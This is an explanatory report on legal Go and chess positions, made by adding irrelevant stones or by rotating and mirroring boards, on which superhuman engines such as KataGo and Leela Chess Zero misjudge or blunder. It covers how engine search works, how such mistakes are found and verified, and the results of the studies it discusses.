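# Realistic board positions on which superhuman Go and chess engines blunder

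## How engines judge a position and how a mistake is recognised

A game engine is a program that evaluates positions in a board game and chooses moves. The best engines have outplayed people for years. Deep Blue beat the chess world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, when experts still expected play of that standard to be ten years away (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). The most important engines today are KataGo for Go, and Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish for chess. All three are open source and still improving. KataGo's site announced a new and very strong network in April 2026, and the Stockfish project has since released Stockfish 19, which clearly beats its predecessor.

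Researchers and players have found legal positions that superhuman Go and chess engines misjudge but an amateur reads correctly. Such positions are hard to collect because no human plays well enough to tell on sight whether an engine's move is right. Anyone who reports a blunder must therefore explain how they know it is one.

### Go and chess in brief

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in the full game. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to a block are its liberties. A player who fills a block's last liberty captures the block and removes its stones. The American Go Association's *Rules of Go* forbid suicide, a move that leaves one's own stones with no liberty and captures nothing. Their ko rule also forbids repeating an earlier whole-board position.

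Under these rules, the opponent can never capture a block that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because that would require filling both, and filling either one first is suicide. A group is alive if its owner can secure two eyes whatever the opponent does, and dead if its owner cannot save it. Dead stones often stay on the board until the end of the game, since both players can see that they are dead and neither wants to use moves on them.

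A player may also pass. Two passes in a row normally end the game, and under the rules of the American Go Association the players then try to agree on which groups are dead. White receives 7.5 points, called komi, for moving second, and the side with more territory (the points it has surrounded) wins. Computers usually skip the agreement. KataGo's training games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which uncaptured stones generally count as alive. A program that passes too early can therefore lose under those rules even when two people would score the game as its win.

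The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Players count material, the pieces each side has left, using rough values of one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. A large lead in material usually wins, but the weaker side can still draw in several ways. Under the laws of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023), the game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, which is called stalemate, or if neither side could ever deliver checkmate from the position.

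Under the fifty-move rule in FIDE's *Article 9*, a player may claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 75 such moves each, the game is drawn automatically. The purpose, according to Hashemi (2023) in *The Saving 75-move rule*, is to stop someone playing on forever in a position that nobody can win. Two identical-looking boards can therefore have different true results, depending on how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. For that reason, "position" here means the arrangement on the board, the side to move, and whatever history the rules or the engine use.

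### From a position to a move

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero both follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced as a single method for several games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its central component is a neural network that takes in a position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each legal move. The value is a single number estimating the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

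The network starts with random parameters and learns only from games against itself. For every move of such a game the program runs a search, described below, which yields its own set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends the program records the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The left-hand term pushes the value output v towards the results that games actually had. The right-hand term pushes the policy output p towards the moves that search preferred. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better lessons for the network, and the loop repeats over millions of games.

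The network learns only about the positions that arise when it plays itself in training, which are called its self-play distribution. Designers do add some variety. In Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), *Diversifying AI*, the program picks its first 30 moves partly at random, in proportion to how highly its search rated them, and after that always plays the top-rated move. But both players are copies of one network, so the kinds of position it tends to avoid may hardly ever occur in training. Zahavy and colleagues tested whether this explains failures on puzzles that people had composed to trick computers. Their version of AlphaZero solved about 12% of one small set. When they started some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved about 76%. A network of the same design could evidently learn to solve most of these puzzles once it met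 them in training. This is good evidence that gaps in the self-play distribution explain the failures, though it doesn't show that such training would help with puzzles of a different kind.

In play, the engine does not simply take the move with the highest policy probability. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one visit at a time (the literature also calls a visit a simulation). A visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. The network evaluates that position, and the program works the value into a running average for each move along the path, reversing the sign at every turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. At each position s on the way down, the program follows the move a with the highest total of

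$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The PUCT rule guides the search using Q(s,a), the average value found so far after the move; P(s,a), the move's prior, which is the policy output for it; N(s), the number of visits to the position; N(s,a), the number of visits to the move; and a constant c. The prior draws the search towards moves that look promising, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and the visit counts draw it towards moves it has visited less. When the search has used its allotted visits, the engine plays the most visited move.

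Search adds a lot of playing strength. Zahavy and colleagues put AlphaZero's policy output without search about 1,000 Elo rating points below the full program. With a gap that large, the weaker player would be expected to score less than 1% of the available points.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which values a position by the best reply available, whereas AlphaZero averages the values of the positions it searches from there. Stockfish stops searching a line when another line is already better or when rules of thumb mark it as hopeless. It relies on speed, and when Silver and colleagues compared the two engines in 2017, it examined 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80 thousand.

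### How search can miss a good move

Suppose the correct move in some position has a prior of 0.001. That isn't a freakish figure in Go, where an even spread over the 361 points of an empty board would give each of them about 0.003. Fix c at 1.25. As long as the move has no visits, the denominator in the PUCT rule is 1, so after 50 visits to the position the move's bonus is

$$1.25 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.009$$

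If the move the search favours has an average value of 0.4, and an unvisited move starts at 0, as it does in the program of Zahavy and colleagues, the unvisited move needs a bonus of roughly 0.4 before the search tries it. The bonus grows only with the square root of the visits, so reaching 0.4 takes (0.4 / 0.00125)², or about 100,000 visits. At 800 visits, AlphaZero's budget for each move in training, the bonus is 0.035.

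Some engines treat unvisited moves somewhat more favourably than this arithmetic suggests. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, in which c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, so the bonus reaches 0.4 after about 32,000 visits. KataGo, described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), starts unvisited moves at the position's average value minus at most 0.2. With Wu's c of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.001 closes a gap of 0.2 after about 33,000 visits. The program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) is harsher and counts unvisited moves as losses. None of these variants comes close to finding the move in 50 or even 800 visits.

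*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows a Go position in which KataGo, after 50 visits, still had not found a move that kills a large group, because its prior for that move was too small.

If the value output correctly evaluates the position reached on that first visit, the move's average value jumps and search visits it more often. If the value output is wrong as well, the move looks poor and its bonus has just been halved, so the total number of visits must grow about fourfold before search tries the move again. Wu encountered this problem while training KataGo, which adds random noise to the priors at the top of the tree so that search tries unexpected moves. A good move found that way could get a bad initial evaluation and then be neglected. Wu therefore forced search to give a minimum number of visits to any move that had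 received one. The noise and forced visits help the network learn, and Wu turns them off for quick searches that only have to play well.

The same arithmetic applies lower in the tree, where the hidden move may be the opponent's. The engine then overrates its own move because the search has not yet reached the refutation. The MuZero paper notes that this kind of search converges on the true value of a position, so in principle enough visits would correct these errors. But the convergence is asymptotic, and engines have limited time.

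### Three things that can go wrong

A wrong evaluation is an error in the number the engine assigns to a position, such as rating a drawn position as nearly won. The error may not lead to a bad move, because the engine still plays correctly if it has only one legal move or if every sensible move draws.

A wrong move worsens the true result, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. An inelegant move that keeps the win doesn't count, and no move is wrong in a position that is already lost. Lan and colleagues therefore skip positions that their judge evaluates as lost when they search for bad moves. In the remaining positions, they look for engine moves that lower the position's value by at least 0.5, on a scale where 0 is a sure loss and 1 a sure win.

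An engine can misjudge many positions and still not lose a game. To lose because of one, it has to reach the position and err there with the search time it really has, and the opponent has to punish the error. Lan and colleagues concede that they could not systematically steer an engine into the positions they found. That requires a trained adversary, an opponent that learns by trial and error to beat one particular engine from the start of the game.

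### How anyone knows the engine is wrong

Experts' surprise at an engine's move is poor evidence that the move is a mistake. Several of AlphaGo's moves startled professionals, who later studied and learned from them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can easily tell whether a chess engine wins its games, but cannot say what the correct move is in a given position. Four methods get around this problem, but they do not prove the same thing.

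One way to recognise a mistake is to have a stronger engine or a deeper search, called the examiner, judge the engine under test, called the target. Lan and colleagues tested four Go programs and used the strongest, KataGo, with 800 visits to judge them all, including KataGo itself with fewer visits. The method works on any position and runs without human help, so it suits large searches. Its verdicts are well-informed estimates. An examiner that uses the same network as the target may have the same blind spot, and Lan and colleagues admit that theirs could also make elementary mistakes. Their partial fix was to make it search a particular move that it might otherwise neglect. Even verdicts from deep analysis can change when the analysis is extended. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* of 2026 extended an already deep analysis of Go on a small board. Most lines previously called drawn stayed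 drawn, but the evaluations of some other variations changed greatly.

A logical rule can reveal a mistake without a stronger player to judge it. Fluri and colleagues use consistency checks, which compare an engine's evaluations of positions whose true values must agree, such as a chess position and its mirror image with the colours exchanged. If the evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, however strong the engine is. The check doesn't show which one is wrong or what the right evaluation would be. An engine that makes the same error on both boards also passes, so passing is only weak evidence of accuracy.

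An exact solution proves whether a move was a mistake. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, tables computed backwards from checkmate give the true result. In Go, Wu mentions a version of an algorithm by Benson that can prove some areas safe even if the opponent plays there any number of times in a row. However, exact methods cover only small or closed-off positions, not the middle of a real game. They also don't show whether the mistake was a simple one, since the winning line might run to a hundred moves that no human would find.

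The last of the four methods is human judgement. Checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and a person who could never beat KataGo can still follow a three-move capture once someone points it out. Only this method tests the striking part of the claim, that an amateur sees what the engine misses. It is most reliable when the proof is short and forced. Lan and colleagues showed three amateurs a sample of their positions, along with the better move. The amateurs could confirm fewer of the mistakes when the target engine had used search, because those mistakes were subtler. Human judgement about who is ahead in a quiet, complicated position is much less reliable, as professionals have been learning from engines for a decade.

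In the best cases, a deep search finds the error, and a person or a solver then confirms it by reasoning that does not depend on any network.

### Degrees of realism

FIDE calls a chess position illegal only if no series of legal moves could have led to it, so a legal position can still be one that no player would ever see. In this report, a realistic position is a legal one that comes from actual play, or is close enough to such a position that a player would not find it strange to continue from it.

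The most realistic test positions come from actual games. Fluri and colleagues ran most of their tests on 400,000 positions from a database of master chess, and in one of them Leela Chess Zero recommended a blunder that allowed a mating attack. Next are positions from recorded games with a small change, such as the Go positions that Lan and colleagues made by adding one or two pointless stones. These positions are adversarial, meaning that they were found by searching for ones that the target engine would misjudge or misplay.

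Composed positions are less realistic. Players designed many of the puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues tested specifically to defeat computers, and AlphaZero is unlikely to have met anything similar in self-play. Randomly generated positions are the least realistic. For one of their checks, Fluri and colleagues needed boards without pawns, which masters seldom reach, so they generated 200,000 positions by placing the same four pieces for each side at random.

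The order is only rough, because a composed endgame or a random scatter of eight pieces can look ordinary. A position from a human game may also be unfamiliar to the engine, since people reach positions that two copies of a strong network would avoid when playing each other. How much realism a case needs depends on the claim. Showing that an engine is unreliable for analysing club games requires positions from club games, but random positions are enough to show that a network has not learned that rotating a pawnless board leaves the result unchanged.

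## Go positions altered by one or two meaningless stones

Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Anyone can see an extra stone on a Go board, so Lan and colleagues looked for changes that are visible but irrelevant. Their program takes a position from a recorded game, adds one or two stones that don't affect the outcome, and checks whether an engine that was right before is now wrong. They were the first to search automatically for blunders of this kind by superhuman Go engines.

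Lan and colleagues mention some weaknesses that players already knew about, namely ladders, "long dragons" (groups strung out across the board) and composed problems that take millions of visits to solve. They attribute the ladder and dragon errors to convolutional networks, which evaluate the board by building up from small neighbourhoods. In those cases the engine errs on ordinary positions, whereas here it plays the ordinary position correctly and errs only after the extra stones are added, so the blunder is hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge or reading power.

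### The E1 and E11 example

One of the altered positions comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Go coordinates give the column as a letter and the row as a number, counting from the bottom left. Black is to move and can either kill a large white group by playing E1, on the bottom edge, or save four black stones by playing E11. Killing the group is worth far more, and KataGo with 50 visits plays E1.

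Lan and colleagues then add a stone at B19, next to the top left corner, and another at P1, on the bottom edge ten columns to the right of E1. Neither stone changes the best move or either side's chances. With the same 50 visits, KataGo now plays E11, which rescues the four stones but gives up the kill, and it probably loses the game as a result. The policy output for E1 is now too low for a 50-visit search to find the move.

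An amateur can see the mistake just by noticing that E1 still kills the white group and that the group is worth much more than four stones.

### What counts as a meaningless stone

Lan and colleagues describe a position by the list of moves that led to it. To alter it, they append two moves, one for each player, so that the same player is to move as before. Both players add a stone in the two-stone attack, while one adds a stone and the other passes in the one-stone attack. Two people could therefore reach any of the altered positions from the recorded game by wasting a turn each.

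The examiner, KataGo with 800 visits, decides whether the stones are meaningless. Its network has 40 blocks (a block is a group of layers, so more blocks make a deeper network). Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the player to move wins from position s, and let s′ be the altered position. The two positions count as equivalent if

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$$

For two stones, this test isn't enough because two important moves can cancel out. If Black and White each make a big capture in different corners, the winning chances may stay the same even though the board is very different. So the examiner also evaluates the position with each stone added alone and the other player passing, and each estimate must stay within 0.1 of the original.

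In the Go experiments, the stones must also lie in settled territory. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and the program uses only points where this prediction is at least 0.8 in absolute value. A stone there usually wastes a turn, and people can check that quickly. The restriction makes mistakes harder to find. When Lan and colleagues tested KataGo's network on four collections of games, they found serious mistakes in every game without the restriction and in 80% to 100% of games with it, depending on the collection.

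Some of the stones called meaningless have a small value. The test measures winning chances, not points, so a stone that gains a few points can still pass if the gain doesn't affect who wins. For example, an added white stone at J3 threatened to capture a black stone at J2. This helped White, but too little to change the estimated winning chances.

### What counts as a mistake

Lan and colleagues search separately for wrong evaluations, which they call value attacks, and for wrong moves, which they call policy attacks. Let v be the target's own estimate of the winning chances. A value attack succeeds if

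$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge \eta$$

where η is a threshold that the experimenters choose, usually 0.5 or 0.7. The target has to be nearly right about the recorded position and badly wrong about the altered one. At a threshold of 0.5, it might put the player's chances at 20% when the examiner puts them at 75%.

For wrong moves, the criterion is how much the new move costs. Let Q(s, a) be the examiner's estimate of the player's chances after move a. If the target chooses a on the recorded board and a′ on the altered one, a policy attack succeeds if

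$$|Q(s,a) - V(s)| \le 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s',a') - V(s')| \ge \eta$$

Lan and colleagues add two conditions to make the mistake easier for people to check, since they can compare two moves without working out the whole position. The original move must still be good on the altered board, and the new move must already have been bad on the recorded board. For example, E1 is the right move on both boards and E11 is wrong on both, but KataGo switches from E1 to E11 on the altered board.

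Because the examiner may share the target's blind spots, Lan and colleagues give it a hint. They take the best move it found on the recorded board, a\*, play it on the altered board, and let the examiner evaluate the result. The opponent is then to move, so they subtract that estimate from 1, and they keep the higher of the two numbers:

$$\max\bigl(V(s'),\; 1 - V(s' \text{ after } a^*)\bigr)$$

This makes sense because a position is worth at least as much to the player to move as any single move in it. It also lets the program look for mistakes by an engine as strong as the examiner. But the hint can only raise the estimate for the player to move, so the method misses the error if the target and the examiner both overlook a threat by the opponent.

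### Searching a whole game

Checking everything with the examiner would be very slow. A game has about 300 positions with around 150 legal moves in each, so searching each move with 800 visits would take 36 million visits to find out which single stones are meaningless. The program then has to try the stones in pairs. Lan and colleagues discarded the meaningful moves, along with positions where the evaluation from the examiner's network differed from that of its search by more than 0.1. That still left an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game. Checking them all with the examiner would take another 480 million visits.

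Their program works as follows:

1. It starts from the final position of the game and moves backwards.
2. At each recorded position it compares the target with the examiner. If the target is already wrong there, it skips the position.
3. It lists the meaningless moves for each colour.
4. It adds each possible pair of stones and runs the target on the result.
5. If the target's answer passes a cheap test, it runs the examiner on the altered position and checks the full criteria. It stops at the first success.

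The program tries one stone first and goes on to two only if it finds nothing.

Working backwards through the game saves time in step 3. If an extra black stone on a given point would still gain something after move 200, it would very likely have gained something after move 199 too, when the board was less settled. The program can therefore carry its list of meaningful moves back from each position to the one before.

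Lan and colleagues prove that this is valid under three assumptions: the order of moves doesn't affect the resulting position, the move played in the game was the best one with or without the extra stone, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. The positions before and after a best move have the same value. Since the order of moves doesn't matter, this also holds with the extra stone on the board, so a gain after move 200 is also a gain after move 199.

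The assumptions hold for most Go positions but not all. For example, a stone can hurt its owner by filling one of their own group's eyes. As a safeguard, the program still quickly evaluates each move, and it runs the full examiner when the quick result contradicts the move's current label.

The cheap test in step 5 saves much more. It follows from the triangle inequality:

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \;\ge\; |v(s') - V(s')| - |V(s) - V(s')| \;\ge\; \eta - 0.1$$

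Suppose the examiner values the recorded position at 0.7. If the added stones are meaningless, it must value the altered position between 0.6 and 0.8. If the target values the altered position at 0.5, it is off by at most 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The program can discard this candidate without running the examiner on it, because the test uses only the examiner's existing value for the recorded position. Lan and colleagues found that the test removes more than 99% of the altered positions. When searching for wrong moves, the program first checks whether the target's new move would have been a blunder on the recorded board.

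In the search for wrong moves by KataGo's network at a threshold of 0.5, the program ran the target on an average of 128,228 positions per game and the examiner on only 666. A brute-force search would run the examiner on every position that the target had evaluated. Counting one visit for each run of the target and 800 for each run of the examiner, the speed-up is

$$\frac{128{,}228 \times 800}{128{,}228 + 666 \times 800} \approx 155$$

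The advantage mostly disappears when the target also searches. Against KataGo with 50 visits, the examiner ran 41,702 times and the target ran 89,512 times, and the same formula gives a speed-up of about two. This helps explain why the experiments with search are much smaller than the ones without it.

### Results for networks without search

Lan and colleagues tested the open-source programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 visits.

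The 99 games came from five sources. AlphaGo Zero played 19 of them against itself and 20 against AlphaGo Master, another version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Master played another 20 against human champions. The remaining 40 were finals of two professional tournaments, the LG Cup and the faster Asian TV Cup. For some tests, Lan and colleagues added amateur games from Fox, a popular Go server.

The table gives the percentage of the 99 games in which the program found at least one mistake by the network alone. In each cell, the left number is for one stone and the right number is for two.

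| Engine | Wrong evaluation, threshold 0.5 | Wrong evaluation, threshold 0.7 | Wrong move, threshold 0.5 | Wrong move, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

These rates are per game, not per position. In 92% of the games, the program found at least one position with two extra stones on which KataGo's network blundered. It tried an average of more than a hundred thousand altered positions per game.

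Lan and colleagues also tested KataGo's network for extreme mistakes, using a threshold of 0.9. At this threshold, a mistake means judging a nearly certain win to be a nearly certain loss, or the reverse, or playing a move that throws away a nearly certain win. With two added stones, they found such misjudgments in 62% of games and such moves in 48%.

Playing strength does not protect an engine from wrong evaluations. At the 0.5 threshold, the program needed fewer tries against KataGo than against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, although KataGo is much stronger than both. CGI was the easiest target, and the program found a wrong evaluation after only 40 tries on average. Lan and colleagues say that stronger engines are better at resisting wrong moves, but the table clearly supports this only for KataGo. With two stones and a threshold of 0.7, Leela Zero erred in more games than either of the weaker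 engines.

The type of game made some difference. Averaged over the four engines, at a threshold of 0.7 and with two stones, the program found wrong moves in 96% of the LG Cup games and 87% of the amateur games. The lowest figure was 80%, for the 60 games AlphaGo Master played against human champions without losing. Lan and colleagues suspected that such one-sided games are hard to attack because the winner is obvious and one bad move rarely loses the game for a player with a huge lead.

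To test whether the closeness of a game affects the success rate, researchers generated games between a strong version of KataGo and a weaker one. The one-stone search for wrong moves failed in all 20 games when the weaker version had only 5 visits per move. The success rate rose as the weaker version got more visits and the games became closer. The rates in the table therefore depend partly on how close the chosen games were.

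### Results with search

Because tests with search are slow, Lan and colleagues ran them only on KataGo, using the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and a threshold of 0.5. The table again gives percentages of games, for one and two stones. One visit means KataGo used its network without search.

| KataGo's visits | Wrong evaluation | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 84 / 100 |
| 5 | 89 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
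| 10 | 89 / 95 | 95 / 100 |
| 25 | 84 / 89 | 79 / 100 |
| 50 | 53 / 58 | 21 / 68 |

According to the abstract, KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of these games after two stones are added. In the table, however, 58% is the rate of wrong evaluations, and the rate of wrong moves is 68%. There are only 19 games, so these percentages represent 11 and 13 games, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 46% to 85%.

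With one stone added, KataGo played wrong moves in only two or three more games at 5 or 10 visits than with no search at all. Lan and colleagues conclude that a handful of visits cannot make up for bad outputs from the network. Increasing the search from 25 to 50 visits did help. The number of games with a wrong move fell from 15 to 4 after one added stone, and from 19 to 13 after two.

The rates per game also understate how much search helps, because the program keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of positions. When KataGo used its network alone, the program found a wrong move in every game, after an average of about 18,000 tries. At 50 visits, it made about 90,000 tries per game and succeeded in 68% of games. If that average includes the games where it failed, it needed roughly 130,000 tries for each success. By that measure, 50 visits made the blunders about seven times rarer. They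 were rare even without search, so two random stones dropped into settled territory are unlikely to make KataGo blunder.

Fifty visits is a small number. KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, allows 500 per move, and many users allow far more. Lan and colleagues argue that more visits would require more computation and that the best Go programs are already superhuman with 50. But their example is MuZero, and they do not measure how well KataGo plays with 50 visits. They show one position in which an engine with 100 visits fails to save a large white group after two stones are added. The table has no results above 50 visits, but the steep fall between 25 and 50 suggests that rates at 500 would be much lower.

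### What amateurs could confirm

So far, the only evidence that these are mistakes comes from another KataGo search. Lan and colleagues therefore picked 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, and dan grades then count up, so all three were experienced.

The amateurs first judged the added stones. In 90% of the examples, they quickly saw that the stones were meaningless. They agreed about the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. The white stone at J3 was one of these difficult cases because judging it required a careful count of both sides' territory.

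Lan and colleagues then had the amateurs judge the engines' moves, showing them the original board with the engine's original move and the altered board with its new one. The amateurs recognised every new move as one that turned a win into a loss when the engine had used only its network, and 70% of them when it had used search. They could not confirm the 100-visit blunder. The engine's move lets the white group die, but what follows is hard for a person to verify.

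The abstract summarizes this by stating that 90% of the examples lead the engine to play an obviously inferior move. In the study itself, however, 90% is the share of added stones that the amateurs quickly judged meaningless.

The study supports the main claim more fully for networks without search than for KataGo with search. The amateurs were shown the better move, so the study shows that they could recognise the mistake but not that they would have found the right move in a game. It also doesn't support the paper's claim that the mistakes are obvious to beginners, because no beginners took part. But the amateurs' comparison of the two moves is fair for this question, because the engine itself had chosen the better move before the stones were added.

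### The same search in NoGo

Lan and colleagues also tried their method on NoGo, a game with Go's board and stones in which capturing is illegal and a player with no legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts, so they checked the mistakes with a weak program that used an older kind of tree search without a neural network, running 1,000 simulations per move. It had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target, the network of an AlphaZero-style program playing without search. The full program, searching with 800 visits, was the examiner.

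The board was 9 by 9, and each game had only about 10,000 altered positions to try. Lan and colleagues dropped the requirement that stones lie in settled territory. In half of the 20 games, they still found a wrong move at the 0.5 threshold that the weak program could confirm. The quick test made the search 307 times faster than brute force.

The NoGo result suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to Go or to KataGo. It also doesn't rely on human judgement, since a program that never wins a game against the target could still recognise some of the target's mistakes. But the target had no search, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a NoGo engine with search would do.

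### The influence of the last move

Lan and colleagues noticed that many of the wrong moves in their examples depended on which move had been played last. In the game behind the E1 example, White had just played at E3, two points above E1. If KataGo receives the altered board with E3 marked as the latest move, its network chooses E1 even without search. The stones at B19 and P1 cause the mistake largely by taking over the most recent places in the move history.

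KataGo's network receives recent moves as input, along with the stones on the board. The history covers five moves, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page about attacks on KataGo. After the two stones are added, E3 is still in the input, but as the third most recent move rather than the last.

A participant in Hoffmann's 2025 forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* quotes an explanation by Wu, KataGo's author, of why networks learn to rely on recent moves. In self-play training, a search much stronger than the bare network chose every earlier move. The move history is therefore useful evidence of what matters on the board, and the network learns to predict the next move assuming that play so far has been good.

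Wu illustrates this with a corridor that has a lever at each end, one good and one bad. The search can identify the good lever, but the network can't. If the search has just moved the player one step left, the network's best prediction is another step left. This keeps the search from exploring pointless paths back and forth. Wu adds that the assumption does little harm when it fails in lines where someone has already blundered, because good players won't choose those lines anyway.

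In the altered Go positions, the assumption fails for the position that the engine has to play. Black has just played elsewhere instead of killing the white group, and White has played elsewhere instead of saving it. If two strong players had done that, it would be good evidence that E1 was not urgent, so one would expect a network trained on such players to give E1 a low policy output.

Lan and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They put the moves of the game in a different order, so that the same position arises with earlier moves at the end of the history. If the reordered game is legal, they run the network on both versions and average the policy outputs:

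$$p_r(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p(a \mid s) + p(a \mid \bar{s})\bigr)$$

where s̄ is the reordered version. On the 19 AlphaGo Zero games, this reduced the success rate for wrong moves by KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Both figures are lower than those for KataGo with 25 visits, although averaging needs only two runs of the network. But the program could still find a wrong move in 17 of the 19 games, so dependence on the last few moves is at best part of the explanation.

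KataGo now has an option for this problem in *gtp_example.cfg*, which can limit the influence of "bad or bogus move sequences" in the history on its move predictions. The option is on by default for analysis and off by default for play. The file suggests turning it on for play if KataGo has to continue from a position reached by moves it did not choose, as in these experiments. Someone who loads the E1 position into an analysis program today may therefore get a different answer from the one Lan and colleagues got.

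### Newer networks and deeper search

No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on newer KataGo networks, or with hundreds or thousands of visits. KataGo has changed a good deal since the 40-block network. Its *Releases* page describes a new network design that trains faster and learns more effectively, and an early network of this design roughly matched the older 60-block networks in strength. According to the same page, the search now tries new moves sooner when the moves it has examined turn out worse than expected. That would help in the E1 position only if E11's evaluation dropped, and E11 may keep a good evaluation until the search finds the kill, because it saves four stones.

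KataGo was harder to push into wrong moves than the three weaker engines, so stronger networks may well be harder to mislead. But KataGo was no harder to push into wrong evaluations, which is a reason for caution.

The nearest recent work, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), adds stones to measure how tense a position is rather than to cause blunders. It takes positions from 200 games that KataGo played against itself at 1,000 visits per move, places extra stones at random, and measures tension from the changes in KataGo's evaluations. Using one random placement instead of 100 changes the measured tension by only a few per cent of its peak. The study captures KataGo's typical response to an extra stone. It would probably miss the rare blunder-causing pairs that Lan and colleagues were looking for, because a pair that turns up once in a hundred thousand tries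 would barely affect an average.

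## Chess positions rotated, mirrored or advanced by one move

The Go experiments needed a deeper search to judge which moves were mistakes. Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks would work on chess even if nothing stronger than the engine existed, because they only compare the engine's evaluations of related positions with each other.

The method uses two relations that a person can verify: P, which holds between positions, and Q, which holds between values. The tester chooses them so that whenever P holds between some positions, Q must hold between their true values. An engine f is consistent if

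$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\bigr)$$

for all positions. For example, P might be "x₂ is the mirror image of x₁" and Q "the two values are equal". There are far too many chess positions to check them all, so the method can't show that an engine is consistent, but one failure is enough to show that it isn't. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and use it on programs whose correct output they cannot work out independently.

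The size of a failure puts a lower limit on the error. If two positions have the same true value y, and the engine evaluates them at a and b, then

$$|a - b| \le |a - y| + |b - y|$$

so at least one evaluation is off by half the difference or more. On Leela Chess Zero's scale from −1 to +1, a disagreement of 1.0 means an error of at least 0.5 somewhere.

### Four pairs of positions with related values

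A chessboard has a direction only because pawns move one way and castling needs the king and rook on their original squares. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflecting it top to bottom, left to right or across either diagonal, doesn't change the position's true value. Fluri and colleagues call these seven changes board transformations.

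Colour mirroring works on any position and produces the same game with the colours exchanged. Every piece changes colour, the board flips top to bottom so that pawns still advance the right way, and the turn passes to the other colour.

The other two checks advance the game by one move. Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for instance when the king is in check and has one square to go to. Playing a forced move can't change the result. Leela scores each position from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, so the scores before and after the move should be opposites. If Black's score is −0.3 before the move, White's should be +0.3 after it.

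The recommended-move check does the same with the move the engine rates best. Leela's evaluation of a position is by definition its evaluation of that move, so playing the move should leave the evaluation roughly unchanged. It can still shift slightly, because the engine is predicting an uncertain result and the game is now closer to its end. Fluri and colleagues estimate this harmless drift at about 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves (single turns by one player) left. With 60 half-moves left, the drift is less than 0.02, and they don't count such small changes as failures.

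### How often Leela disagreed with itself

Fluri and colleagues ran Leela with 400 visits per position, which they consider enough for superhuman play, and removed nearly all randomness from the program to make the results reproducible. The 400,000 positions they took from master games were all middlegames, because openings and endgames have been studied much more thoroughly. Each position occurred after move 15 and had at least ten pieces, including more than five that were neither pawns nor kings. For the board transformations, they used 200,000 random pawnless boards and recorded the largest difference that any transformation produced.

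The table gives the percentage of positions on which two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 | < 0.01 |
| Recommended moves | 19.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Forced moves | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Colour mirroring | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

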